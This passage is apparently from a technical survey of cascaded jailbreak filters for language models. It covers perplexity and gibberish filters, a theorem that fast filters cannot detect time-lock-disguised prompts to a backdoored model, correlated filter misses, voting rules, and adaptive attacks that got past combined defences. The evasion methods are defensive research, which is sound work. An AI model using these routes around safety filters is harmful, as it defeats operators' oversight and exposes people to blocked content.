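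All these figures come from mostly English prose. NVIDIA warns that both its filters produce significantly more false positives on code and languages other than English, but gives no numbers. Shi and colleagues expect the same problem with code, web addresses and mathematics. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities in short prompts that contained code, mathematical expressions, misspelt English or words from other languages. One-word messages such as "yes" and "thanks" had no defined perplexity, so an operator needs a separate rule for them.

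There are no comparable measurements for hashes (the random-looking strings that software uses to identify files) or for genetic sequences, and characters per token and perplexity can give conflicting results for them. If a tokeniser cuts a DNA sequence into single letters, the sequence averages one character per token, far below the *Broken-Token* thresholds. But its perplexity could be as low as about 4, because DNA uses only four letters and a model that has recognised the pattern can rule out everything else. Blocking such text would refuse ordinary work by biologists, but exempting it as noise would skip the checks in a field where services filter most strictly.

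### Four things to do with labelled text

| Action | Harmful labelled text it misses | Extra cost | Harmless labelled text it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow as harmless noise | All of it, including whatever the model can read | None, and it saves the later stages | None |
| Block | None | None in computation | All of it |
| Decode and check again | Text that the decoder can't restore, or restores badly | Under 0.1 milliseconds for one known encoding, or extra model calls for unknown ones | Text that the filter flags after decoding |
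| Escalate | Text that the next stage can't read either | One run of the next stage per labelled text | Text that the next stage flags |

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 disguised harmful ones that its model can read. Its gibberish filter labels 0.8% of the harmless requests (8,000) and 99 of the disguised ones. If the service allows labelled text, all 99 reach the model. If it blocks labelled text, none of them do, but it refuses 8,000 harmless requests. If it escalates labelled text to a stage that catches 70% of the disguised requests and flags 2% of the harmless ones, about 30 disguised requests get through and the service refuses 160 harmless ones, but it has to run that stage 8,099 more times.

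A more accurate gibberish filter wouldn't help the service that allows labelled text. If the filter labelled all 100 disguised requests instead of 99, one more would skip the remaining checks. That service would be safer without the filter, because the later stages could then catch some of the requests.

#### Allow

Large models can read many encodings that small filters can't, so if a service allows text that a small filter labels as gibberish, a disguised request with that label never reaches a stronger stage. Allowing gibberish seems reasonable if the designer assumes that text a filter can't read means nothing to the model either. This is true of random keystrokes, and checking them with an expensive filter wastes money.

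A chain can have the same blind spot without a gibberish label. *Reflex-Guard* turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then classifies those numbers. Its developers report that encoded prompts look much like harmless ones in this form, so they decode text first. Without a decoder, a classifier like this at the first stage of an escalate-on-flag cascade would allow encoded requests because they had a low score.

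#### Block

Blocking closes this gap for any text that gets the label, including text in encodings that nobody anticipated. It suits a service with a narrow purpose, such as a shop's help desk, where customers rarely need to send code or hashes. On a coding assistant, or a service with users in many countries, false positives repeatedly affect the same people. A programmer who pastes in log files every day may be refused every day, even if the average false-positive rate is below 1%.

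#### Decode and check again

For a known encoding, decoding is fast and exact. *Reflex-Guard*'s decoder and related checks add less than 0.1 milliseconds to a process that takes 37.6 milliseconds. But the decoder has to detect encoded text first, and harmless text can resemble it. The detection rule printed in the paper would match any ordinary word of four letters or more, so the working version is presumably stricter.

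For unknown encodings, Zhang and colleagues used the guarded model as the decoder in *Blind, Not Weak*. They forbade it to answer the request, so that the decoding step couldn't itself produce harmful content. With the guard WildGuard, decoding lowered refusals of harmless requests sent as text from 79% to 68%, but raised them from 17% to 57% for requests inside images. (As before, these are prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly.)

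Checking the text both before and after decoding reduced successful attacks more reliably than any other step, but it also increased wrongful refusals for all ten combinations of guard and model. No setting of the decoding defence, in any combination, kept the attacker's success rate at 40% or below while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests. The test is demanding, because the attacker succeeds on a harmful request if any of the eleven disguises works.

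#### Escalate

Escalating avoids a final decision based on readability alone. The extra cost is small if the label is rare.

The next stage has to be able to read the text, however. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard blocked almost no ciphers in *Unread or Unenforced?*, so escalating ciphers to either one would be almost the same as allowing them. It is often better to escalate to a check on the model's answer, which may be in plain language. An operator can also send labelled text to a decoder first and escalate whatever the decoder fails to restore.

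### What documented products do

Several products include a gibberish or perplexity check, and their documentation mostly describes blocking the text, flagging it or letting the operator choose. NeMo Guardrails treats a score above the threshold as a jailbreak attempt. Protect AI says its scanner detects and flags nonsense, with blocking optional. Guardrails AI's *Gibberish Text* (2024) validator checks a model's output and has separate settings for the threshold and for the action when a text fails. Cloud APIM's *Prompt contains gibberish guardrail* uses an LLM to classify the text and blocks nonsense before it reaches the main model. FlowX AI's example configuration flags gibberish, but its library can also allow, redact or block it.

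No public documentation appears to describe a production system that labels text as gibberish and then lets it skip the remaining safety filters, so this is a design error to avoid rather than an observed incident. Operators could easily make it, because vendors offer some gibberish detectors to keep conversations coherent rather than to stop attacks. Cloud APIM's guardrail, for example, is meant to prevent irrelevant or low-quality answers, and an operator with that aim might see no reason to run a stronger filter on nonsense.

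Another mistake is to use a perplexity check in place of a harm filter. NVIDIA's tutorial *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents its checks as a cheaper alternative to having an LLM examine every prompt. They take an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU. An operator who removed the LLM check to save money would rely on filters that caught 49 of 50 machine-made attacks but only 31% of the broader set of jailbreaks.

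The closest documented practice to "allow" is in software that removes personal data from documents. Limina's *Gibberish Detection* scores how nonsensical the text is around each name or number the software detects. A high score suggests a false positive, caused for instance by a poor scan. This is sensible for scanned documents, where noise is usually accidental. If a safety filter discounted its harm flags the same way, an attacker could cancel a flag by surrounding the request with noise.

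## What a filter weaker than the model cannot do

If a filter can't read an encoding, its operator can add a decoder or train the filter on more examples. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such repairs can't remove every blind spot if certain cryptographic puzzles exist. For some language models, no input filter could then distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones while running much faster than the model. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that this speed gap is realistic because developers use far more computing power on what a model can do than on keeping it safe.

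### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. The best-known version, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a given number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n*, and repeats this *t* times. The last remainder is the key to the message. With *n* = 77, a starting number of 2 and *t* = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and the key is 16.

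Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand processors finish no sooner than one. But whoever made the puzzle knows the factors of *n* and can use them to skip the squarings. For example, ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 immediately. In a real puzzle, *n* has hundreds of digits, and finding its factors would take far longer than doing the squarings.

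Nobody has proved that a solver without the factors has no shortcut. Ball and colleagues rely on the fact that cryptographers have searched for decades without finding one. A large quantum computer could break this version, although newer puzzles use problems that may resist such machines. The informal theorem assumes only that time-lock puzzles exist, but the formal proof uses repeated squaring. The researchers leave open whether the proof extends to every kind of puzzle.

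### What the theorem states

The theorem also requires a program *G* that writes innocent prompts like those of ordinary users. A filter must allow nearly all of these prompts, or else a filter that refused everything would count as a success. A simplified version of the theorem follows.

There is a constant ε between 0 and 1 such that, for every model *M* that spends time of about *t* on each token, every sufficiently varied source *G* and every suitably small set of harmful prompts, there exist a second model *M′* and a source of disguised prompts *G′* with three properties:

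1. *M′* responds to a disguised harmful prompt almost exactly as *M* would respond to the plain one.
2. On nearly all innocent prompts, *M′* behaves exactly like *M*.
3. No filter whose running time is well below *t*^ε can distinguish disguised prompts from innocent ones by more than a small margin.

In the theorem, *M′* and *G′* are fixed before the filter, so a single pair defeats every filter that is fast enough, whatever its design or training data. But *M′* is chosen after *M*, so the theorem doesn't imply that the original model has a flaw. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT class that Gluch taught, that the malicious model is a new wrapper around an honest one and that the result doesn't make every deployed model open to jailbreaks.

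The required gap in speed is large. If ε were 1/2 and *t* were a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take well under 1,000 steps. The paper proves that some ε exists without giving its value, so nobody can use the theorem to decide whether a filter a tenth the size of its model is too weak. Ball and colleagues' practical example of the gap is Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters and guards much larger models.

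Size is also an imperfect measure of a filter's strength, because solving a time-lock puzzle requires many steps in sequence. Even a filter as large as the model may do far less sequential work. A filter that processes a prompt once runs through its layers once, while a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs through its own layers 1,000 times.

### Why a fast filter can't separate the prompts

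The proof compares three sets of prompts. A program that writes varied text makes random choices using a string of random bits.

- The first set contains the disguised prompts. The bits behind their wording hide a locked harmful request.
- The second comes from the same writing program, but with truly random bits.
- The third contains innocent prompts from *G* itself.

Let *P₁*, *P₂* and *P₃* be the shares of each set that a given fast filter flags. *P₁* and *P₂* must be nearly equal, because locked bits look random to anyone without time to open the lock. If a fast filter flagged the two sets at clearly different rates, it would also be a fast test for telling locked bits from random ones, and the assumption about puzzles rules that out. *P₂* and *P₃* are nearly equal for a simpler reason, which is that the writing program reproduces *G*'s mix of prompts almost exactly. Even a filter with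 unlimited time couldn't separate those two sets. Together,

|*P₁* − *P₃*| ≤ |*P₁* − *P₂*| + |*P₂* − *P₃*| ≤ δ

where δ is a small number that shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get longer. The model *M′* can still respond to the hidden request, because its developer built it to look for one and it has time to open the lock.

### What this means for a cheap first stage

*P₃* is the filter's false-positive rate, and 1 − *P₁* is its miss rate on disguised prompts. The inequality therefore becomes

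miss rate ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − δ

A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts misses about 99% of the disguised ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because catching half of the disguised prompts would mean flagging about half of the innocent ones too.

The same bound applies to escalation. If a first stage escalates 5% of innocent prompts, it escalates about 5% of disguised ones, so even a perfect last stage lets about 95% through. For these prompts, the first stage does no better than escalating at random. Adding other fast prompt filters doesn't change this, because a chain of them is itself a prompt filter, and the theorem covers it as long as the whole chain is fast enough.

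Training on similar attacks appeared to remove GuardChain's blind spot, but more training data wouldn't help a fast filter with the prompts in the theorem.

### What the theorem doesn't show

The model in the proof is artificial, since an ordinary chatbot would not normally search for a locked message in the random choices behind a prompt's wording. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real damage before. A weakness in Ethereum contracts, programs that control digital money, looked like a theoretical edge case until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The researchers also argue that an outside party filtering a model it can't inspect needs a method that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule a method out.

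That second argument is strong for a regulator or customer who has to trust someone else's closed model. It is weaker for a company that filters a model it trained itself and has no reason to suspect tampering. In the proof, the user needs no secret password, but somebody must have built the model to respond to the hidden request.

The innocent prompts must also vary enough to hide a puzzle. Researchers measure this variety as entropy, which for *N* equally likely prompts is log₂ *N* bits. A help desk that accepts only 1,000 fixed questions has about 10 bits, far too few. A general chatbot accepts long, free-form text, so it easily meets this condition.

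Some accounts describe the result more broadly than the formal statement allows. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents it as applying to any filter-based system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists it among the fundamental limits on monitoring AI. Marinov and Fitzgerald's narrower reading fits the theorem better.

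Real attacks don't have to resemble the construction. Base64, for example, takes almost no computation to decode and looks nothing like an ordinary request, so a filter that misses it lacks a decoder, not computing time. However, later work reported a practical counterpart to the theorem, in which production models followed harmful instructions that their safeguards didn't recognise.

### Using a filter as strong as the model

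The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that can do as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt this is sensible, because an operator who had a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. If the filter isn't trustworthy, somebody has to align it first. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that inputs designed to fool the filter itself might still work.

The first objection assumes the filter could do the model's job. A filter that can only allow or block has fewer ways to cause harm than a chatbot, so an operator might reasonably trust it with that narrower task. The more practical problem is that the strong filter would have to run on every prompt, which would cost more than a cascade.

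Two further theorems cover a model that cooperates with the attacker. Suppose the two share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use. Then, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no prompt filter that runs in a practical amount of time can detect the disguised prompts, even if it takes much longer to run than the model.

There is little evidence on how much extra filtering helps in practice. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave filters larger budgets for querying a model and choosing among its answers. The rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter they tested. But the filters and the labels for harm both relied heavily on keywords, so the remaining harm may reflect the limits of keyword matching rather than too little computation.

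### Checking the answer

The theorem's first property is that *M′* answers a disguised prompt almost exactly as *M* answers the plain one, which helps an output filter. A filter that catches 90% of *M*'s harmful answers from their text alone also catches about 90% of *M′*'s harmful answers to disguised prompts, as long as it runs on every conversation.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about outputs, for cases where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. They use a harmfulness measure, a function that gives each answer a number, with 0 meaning harmless. The measure represents the answer's eventual effects in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. For every model *M*, there exist a model *M′* and a harmfulness measure such that *M′* gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from *M*'s ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter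 examines the prompt as well as the answer and runs for longer than the model.

In the proof, an ordinary-looking answer contains harmful content encoded so that decoding it takes longer than the filter has. The recipient can decode it without a secret key by doing enough computation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this result in a general framework for security proofs.

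The measure of harm, like the model, is purpose-built. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it often is in plain dangerous instructions. As a harder case, they give a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from clients with certain characteristics. An output filter therefore gets around the prompt theorem for direct harms, but not for harms that appear only after much further work.

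*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) studies a different limit, which is whether a policy on outputs is decidable. A policy is decidable if some procedure can always determine whether an output complies. The paper notes that its theorem doesn't rule out weaker guarantees. The limit discussed here doesn't rule them out either, and a filter can be useful without catching every possible harmful answer.

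### Rewriting the prompt

Some filters change a prompt before passing it on, which Ball and colleagues call mitigation. Rewording a disguised prompt would probably destroy a message that depends on its exact wording. Their result on mitigation therefore uses a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that a program adds to text and later detects with a secret key. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, a model can be built to produce harmful output when it detects the mark. Any efficient filter limited to those edits must either reject the marked prompts, which it can't distinguish from innocent ones, or let the mark through.

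The formal version requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key, so it assumes more cooperation than the main theorem does. It is also only as strong as the watermark, and no known watermark survives every possible edit. The result might not hold for a filter that rewrites prompts more heavily, but heavy rewriting can lose the user's meaning, as it did when a model restated requests hidden in program code.

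### Reading the model's activations

The main assumption doesn't apply to a probe, because the model opens the lock and the probe reads the result from the model's activations. The theorem covers only filters outside the model. Their designers may query the model during training, but the filters have no access to its internals in use. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs access to those internals as well as computing power comparable to the model's, and that government auditors should have such access.

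The proof shows that some outside filters must fail, but it doesn't show that access to the model's internals is enough. Someone who built a malicious model could also try to make its activations uninformative. Examining the internals is more promising when the operator trained the model honestly. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that outside guards miss a rich source of evidence by ignoring the model's internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods that examine those states, treats the methods as a complement to ordinary filters rather than a replacement.

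A probe also has to read the activations at the right time. If the model decodes a request while writing its answer, a probe that stops at the end of the prompt reads them too early, so it has to keep running during the answer. A later section covers how well probes work when they run during the answer.

### Refusing what the filter can't interpret

A filter that refuses text it cannot read will stop many encoded requests, but not the disguised prompts in the theorem. Those read like innocent requests, so the filter cannot detect that it has failed to interpret them.

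Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a more general method, which Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020, that lets a classifier answer "I don't know". The classifier looks for two rules that fit all its training examples but disagree about the new input, and abstains if it finds such a pair. Under certain conditions, the method rarely abstains on ordinary inputs and rarely gives a wrong answer on hostile ones. One condition is that the correct rule is among those the classifier considers. For the disguised prompts, the correct rule would have to detect what is behind the lock. No fast rule can do that, so a fast filter can't meet the condition, and it may classify a disguised prompt as harmless without abstaining because all the rules it considers give that answer.

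## Whether combining different filters closes the gaps

In Ball and colleagues' theorem, disguised prompts get past every fast filter, but ordinary blind spots are rarely shared by all filters. GuardChain's neural stage, for example, could catch most of the attacks that its word-frequency classifier allowed. Whether different filters cover one another's gaps depends on how often they miss the same inputs and on the exit rule that connects them.

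### When two filters miss the same inputs

Let *m₁* and *m₂* be the miss rates of two filters, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters always miss the same inputs. Then

P(both miss) = *m₁m₂* + ρ × √(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*) × *m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is the extra overlap. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it is exact for any two filters that judge the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply it to jailbreak defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

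If each filter misses 10% of harmful inputs and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of those inputs. An any-block pipeline misses an input only if both filters do, so its miss rate is 5.5%, compared with 1% under independence. An escalate-on-flag cascade misses an input if either filter does, so its miss rate is *m₁* + *m₂* − P(both miss) = 14.5%, compared with 19% under independence.

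Correlation has opposite effects on the two designs because it changes which requests the filters miss. On 1,000 harmful requests, the two filters make 200 misses in total at any value of ρ. If they miss different requests, the any-block pipeline lets none through, because one filter always catches what the other misses, but the cascade lets all 200 through. If they miss the same 100 requests, both designs let those 100 through.

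The effects are reversed for false positives. The table assumes that each filter flags 5% of harmless requests and, for simplicity, that false positives are as correlated as misses.

| Correlation | Any-block: misses | Any-block: false positives | Escalate-on-flag: misses | Escalate-on-flag: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 8.6% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
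| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Two filters' misses can be correlated even if the filters share no code or training data. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy, and each filter misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they use an encoding that neither filter handles well, and each filter misses 82% of those. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of all harmful requests get past both filters, and the correlation between the filters' misses is 0.64.

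### Why separately built systems fail together

The classic test of the independence assumption comes from ordinary software. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several people each write a version and taking the majority result. This works best if the versions fail independently, because two of them then rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with a trusted reference program's.

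Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed affected programs from both universities. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true after a computer rounds the numbers. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistakes.

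Knight and Leveson concluded from this one small program that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method never works. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that these critics had described their work inaccurately.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. If this holds for guard models, two of the best may share more blind spots than we would expect of models from different makers.

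### What six filters catch between them

Xin and colleagues tested six filters against published attacks, running up to nine on each of five open models and two versions of GPT-4. They used 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless prompts on matching topics. They concluded that nearly every attack technique can be detected by at least one filter.

The table gives their results for four of the attacks on GPT-4o. Each figure is the share of harmful requests for which the filter flagged neither the request nor the answer (GradSafe checks only requests). Some requests that passed the filter still failed to produce a harmful answer.

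| Filter | Automatically reworded | Split into parts | Encrypted inside code | Built up over several turns | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 35% | 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 28% | 17% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 63% | 46% | 0% | 48% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 21% | 90% | 100% | 3% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 14% |
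| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

PromptGuard shouldn't count towards this coverage, because it flagged every harmless prompt too. Without it, the finding still holds but depends heavily on o3, a general reasoning model that let through at most 9% of any attack on any of the seven models. The smaller filters complement one another on some attacks. InjecGuard caught all the encrypted requests, while GradSafe caught none. GradSafe caught 97% of the attacks built up over several turns, and InjecGuard about half. But at least 36% of the split requests must have passed both filters.

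A service gets this combined coverage only if every filter runs and any of them can block a request. In an escalate-on-flag cascade that started with GradSafe, every encrypted request would exit at the first stage and never reach o3.

Running every filter flags more harmless prompts and takes more computation. Without PromptGuard, the other five filters would together flag between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much their false positives overlap, or about 36% if they were independent. These prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. o3 took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. Running o3 only on requests that another filter has flagged would save time and money, but o3 would then not check the harmful requests that filter missed.

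### What a second defence adds

Luo and Han (2026) measured combinations of filters directly in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Despite its name, CASCADE tests layered pipelines in which any stage can block a request, but no early stage can allow one outright.

The study covers 19 attacks and 15 defences. For each harmful goal, an attack gets a fixed number of queries and succeeds if any of them works. Attacks of the same type get the same number, so that none has an unfair advantage from extra attempts. The limit is 5 queries for attacks that dictate the style of the answer or assign the model a persona, 15 for machine-optimised strings, 36 for disguises and 80 for attacks written by another language model.

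Luo and Han ran five effective attacks against two older models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, with different defences in place. They also measured how much each defence reduced the usefulness of three newer models' answers to ordinary requests, as judged by another model. Prompt Guard 2, a small guard model from Meta, reduced attack success by an average of 54.0% and usefulness by 0.8%. Adding a perplexity filter raised the reduction in attack success to 69.6%, but the loss of usefulness rose to 9.1%.

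The third column of this table is a calculation from the two individual reductions, assuming independence.

| Pair of filters | Reduction in attack success, each alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 | 19.2% and 54.0% | 62.8% | 69.6% | 9.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 54.0% and 70.1% | 86.2% | 82.3% | 7.0% |
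| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 54.0% and 79.9% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on answers | 67.0% and 70.8% | 90.4% | 83.7% | 7.4% |

The three pairs of guard models did 4 to 7 points worse than they would have if the models failed independently, while the perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 did 7 points better. This makes sense, because a perplexity filter responds to unusual text and a guard model responds to signs of an attack. But the comparison is rough, because an attacker who gets many attempts may have one that passes only the first filter and another that passes only the second. Each filter alone would then fail to stop the attack, but together they would block both attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore make a pair look more complementary than it is on any single input.

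Complementary filters aren't always the best combination. The perplexity filter alone reduced usefulness by 8.9%, nearly all of the loss from its pair. Pairing Prompt Guard 2 with gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model, stopped more attacks than that pair and reduced usefulness less. The OpenAI model has 20 billion parameters, but the perplexity filter wasn't small either, since it scored text with a 7-billion-parameter model.

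Combining defences on requests and answers worked better still. One pipeline checked requests with Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, and answers with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. It reduced attack success by 94.6% and usefulness by 7.8%, and added about half a second per response. Reminding the model to behave responsibly and adding a third guard on answers raised the reduction in attack success to 97.4%, but increased the delay to 2.2 seconds.

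These results mostly carried over to GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a largely different set of harmful goals. The two pipelines reduced attack success by 92% to 100% and rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on requests alone reduced attack success by 85% to 90% and rejected only 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

However, Luo and Han selected their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models. They acknowledge that this may have excluded attacks aimed at particular defences. Their attackers get many attempts but don't adapt to the chosen defence, so the 97.4% is weak evidence about attackers who do.

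### Attackers who adapt to the combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors of images that had been slightly changed to make a classifier misidentify them. They blocked an image if any detector flagged it, and assumed the attacker knew how all three worked. The detectors raised the average change the attacker had to make from 0.11 to 0.18 on a standard measure of distance, a change still too small for a person to notice.

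One reason was that an image designed to fool one detector often fooled another. Images made to fool either of two of the detectors also fooled the third at least 92% of the time, so the third added little. Images made to fool the third fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. Two other ensembles, whose designers had chosen the parts to complement one another, also failed against an attacker who knew about them. These results show that combining weak defences doesn't necessarily produce a strong one. However, an attacker on a commercial chatbot usually knows less about its filters and can't adjust text as smoothly as pixels.

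Xin and colleagues ran a small test of whether a text attack could adapt to a filter. The original automated attack reworded a request until another model classified the answer as harmful. They changed it to continue until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised its success rate with the filter in place from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% without the filter. The modified attack needed about 70% more rounds of rewording on average.

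Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an entire any-block pipeline in this way. They put seven defences around Vicuna-7B, including a perplexity-type filter, two probes and an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Their main attack used information about which defences were in place to search for fluent wording that got past them. Without any defence, it succeeded on 74% of harmful goals. The guard model cut this to 3%, but five of the other six defences made no clear difference on their own.

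Because the guard provided nearly all the protection, the researchers also tested the other six defences without it. The best of the six let the attack succeed 65% of the time. When the researchers attacked each defence separately, 47% of the goals got past all six, so an operator might expect the combination to let through about that share. When they attacked all six together, 57% got through, which is less than half of the expected improvement over the best single defence. They also tested four pairs of defences, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

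The six defences failed on many of the same goals, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Most of this overlap came from some goals being easier than others, as in the example with easy and hard requests. Two separate runs of the attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, and adjusting for how easily each goal succeeded without any defence removed 71% of the average correlation between defences. The data therefore can't show which defences share a weakness.

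Combining the defences also caused more wrongful refusals than the separate tests suggested. When tested separately, the seven defences refused a combined total of 60 out of 100 harmless prompts. The full pipeline refused 83, including 23 that no single defence had refused. Some of the defences change the prompt or the way the model answers, so combining them can cause refusals that none causes alone. The overlap formula can't predict this because it assumes that each filter receives the same input as it would alone.

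Even the strong guard's effectiveness depended on the attack. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests, got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. These experiments used two small, old models and one set of harmful goals, so the exact rates may not apply to current services. But they show why an operator should test the assembled pipeline by attacking it instead of combining separately measured rates.

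### Voting, averaging and blocking on any flag

An operator who runs several filters can require more than one flag before blocking a request. With three independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 5% of harmless ones, the possible blocking rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any filter flags | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Block if at least two flag | 2.8% | 0.7% |
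| Block only if all three flag (as in an escalate-on-flag cascade) | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Majority voting looks like a good compromise here. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which tests detectors of hostile instructions aimed at web agents, describes the same trade-off, in which voting reduces false positives but also catches fewer attacks. Outside safety, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) found a similar pattern when using language models to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision, accepting either gave the highest recall, and a majority vote of three gave the best F1.

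Correlated errors reduce the value of voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

A panel of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. This made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

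A vote can also discard a correct answer that only a few models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Nobody knows in advance which model is right on a legal question, but an operator of safety filters can choose to block any request that at least one filter flags. Such an any-block pipeline catches every harmful request that any of its filters detects, which is the equivalent of the 98.4%, but it also produces more false positives.

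This matters most for blind spots, where often only one filter can interpret the text. Suppose three filters score an encoded request at 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. An any-block pipeline blocks the request. A majority vote allows it by two to one, and so does averaging, because the mean is 0.35. Averaging is better at combining weak evidence. If the any-block threshold is 0.8 to limit false positives, a request that scores 0.7 at all three filters gets through, but an average with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. (Anthropic combines the scores of a probe and a classifier, as the next section describes.)

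A fair comparison also has to give each rule the same false-positive rate. To keep an any-block pipeline of five filters below 5%, an operator can allow each filter 1%. The limit then holds however the errors are related, but if the false positives overlap, the true total is lower than 5% and the thresholds are stricter than they need to be. To avoid this, *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) puts the filters' scores on a common scale, takes the highest one for each input, and sets a single threshold for it using harmless traffic. This keeps the any-block rule but uses the full 5%. The paper also reports on a weighted combination fitted to labelled examples, which roughly doubled the share of attacks caught in one test but reduced it from 75% to 69% on plainly worded harmful requests to the same model.

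The rules also differ in how much computation they can save. On harmless traffic, an any-block pipeline of three filters usually must run all three, and an average normally needs all three scores. A majority vote can stop once the first two filters agree, without changing the final decision. If only the third filter can decode an encoded request, the first two will usually agree to allow it, so the third won't run.

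## Cascades in production and how they held up under attack

Anthropic and OpenAI both run cascades on live traffic. Anthropic's first stage flags conversations that seem harmful, while OpenAI's flags conversations about sensitive subjects. This difference affects which disguised requests never reach each company's strongest filter.

### From separate filters to a probe cascade

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems that Anthropic built in succession to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

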